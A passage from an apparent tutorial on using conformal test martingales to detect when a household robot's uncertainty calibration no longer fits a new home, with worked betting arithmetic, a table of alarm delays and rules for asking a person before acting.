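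*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the test as a series of bets that the p-values are not uniformly spread. The program starts with a capital of 1, and its running capital is called a conformal test martingale. It bets on each p-value before seeing it. If the data are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Reaching 100 is therefore strong evidence that something has changed.

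Suppose the program bets that more than 15% of requests are misses. It doubles its capital after each miss and multiplies it by 14/17 after each covered request. The bet is fair at a miss rate of 15%, since 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 14/17 = 1. At a miss rate of 30%, the capital grows by about 7% per request and reaches 100 after about 64 requests. The table gives these figures for several miss rates. It assumes the best bet for each rate, so a program that doesn't know the rate needs more requests.

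| Miss rate in the house | Labelled requests until the alarm | Days at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 510 | 51 |
| 25% | about 136 | 14 |
| 30% | about 64 | 6 |
| 40% | about 25 | 3 |
| 60% | about 9 | 1 |

These counts include only requests with known answers. If the robot learns the answer to only one request in five, chosen at random, an alarm at a miss rate of 30% takes about a month. The program could instead test a number it can compute without knowing the answer, such as the planner's highest confidence. That test would quickly detect a dim lamp, but not a misnamed hearing aid.

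A program that keeps betting while nothing changes also loses capital. After 100 ordinary requests, the capital in the example has typically shrunk to about 0.002, so detecting a later rise in the miss rate to 30% takes about 149 requests instead of 64. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses these martingales to detect when a distribution changes. The simplest remedy is to reset the capital to 1 from time to time, but the 1% limit on false alarms then applies to each restart separately.

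### Before the alarm and after it

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the calibration fits the new home, especially in the first weeks, so the robot needs a cautious rule from the day it arrives. It can ask before every action for the first few days, which also produces the local calibration set, and then use the highest score among 29 local requests as its threshold. As more labelled requests arrive, it can lower the threshold to a less extreme score and ask less often. It can also become more cautious before the test raises an alarm, for example by returning to the highest score once the test's capital passes 10.

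After an alarm, the robot should go back to asking before every action until it has collected a new local set, which takes about three days at ten requests a day. The old scores may still be useful if the change is small, but the test detects only that something changed, so a person has to find out whether the cause was new mugs or a faulty camera.

Rare and dangerous steps take much longer to calibrate. A family that uses the microwave once a day would need more than three months to supply the 99 labelled requests that a microwave threshold requires at ε = 0.01, and the robot should ask about every bowl until then.
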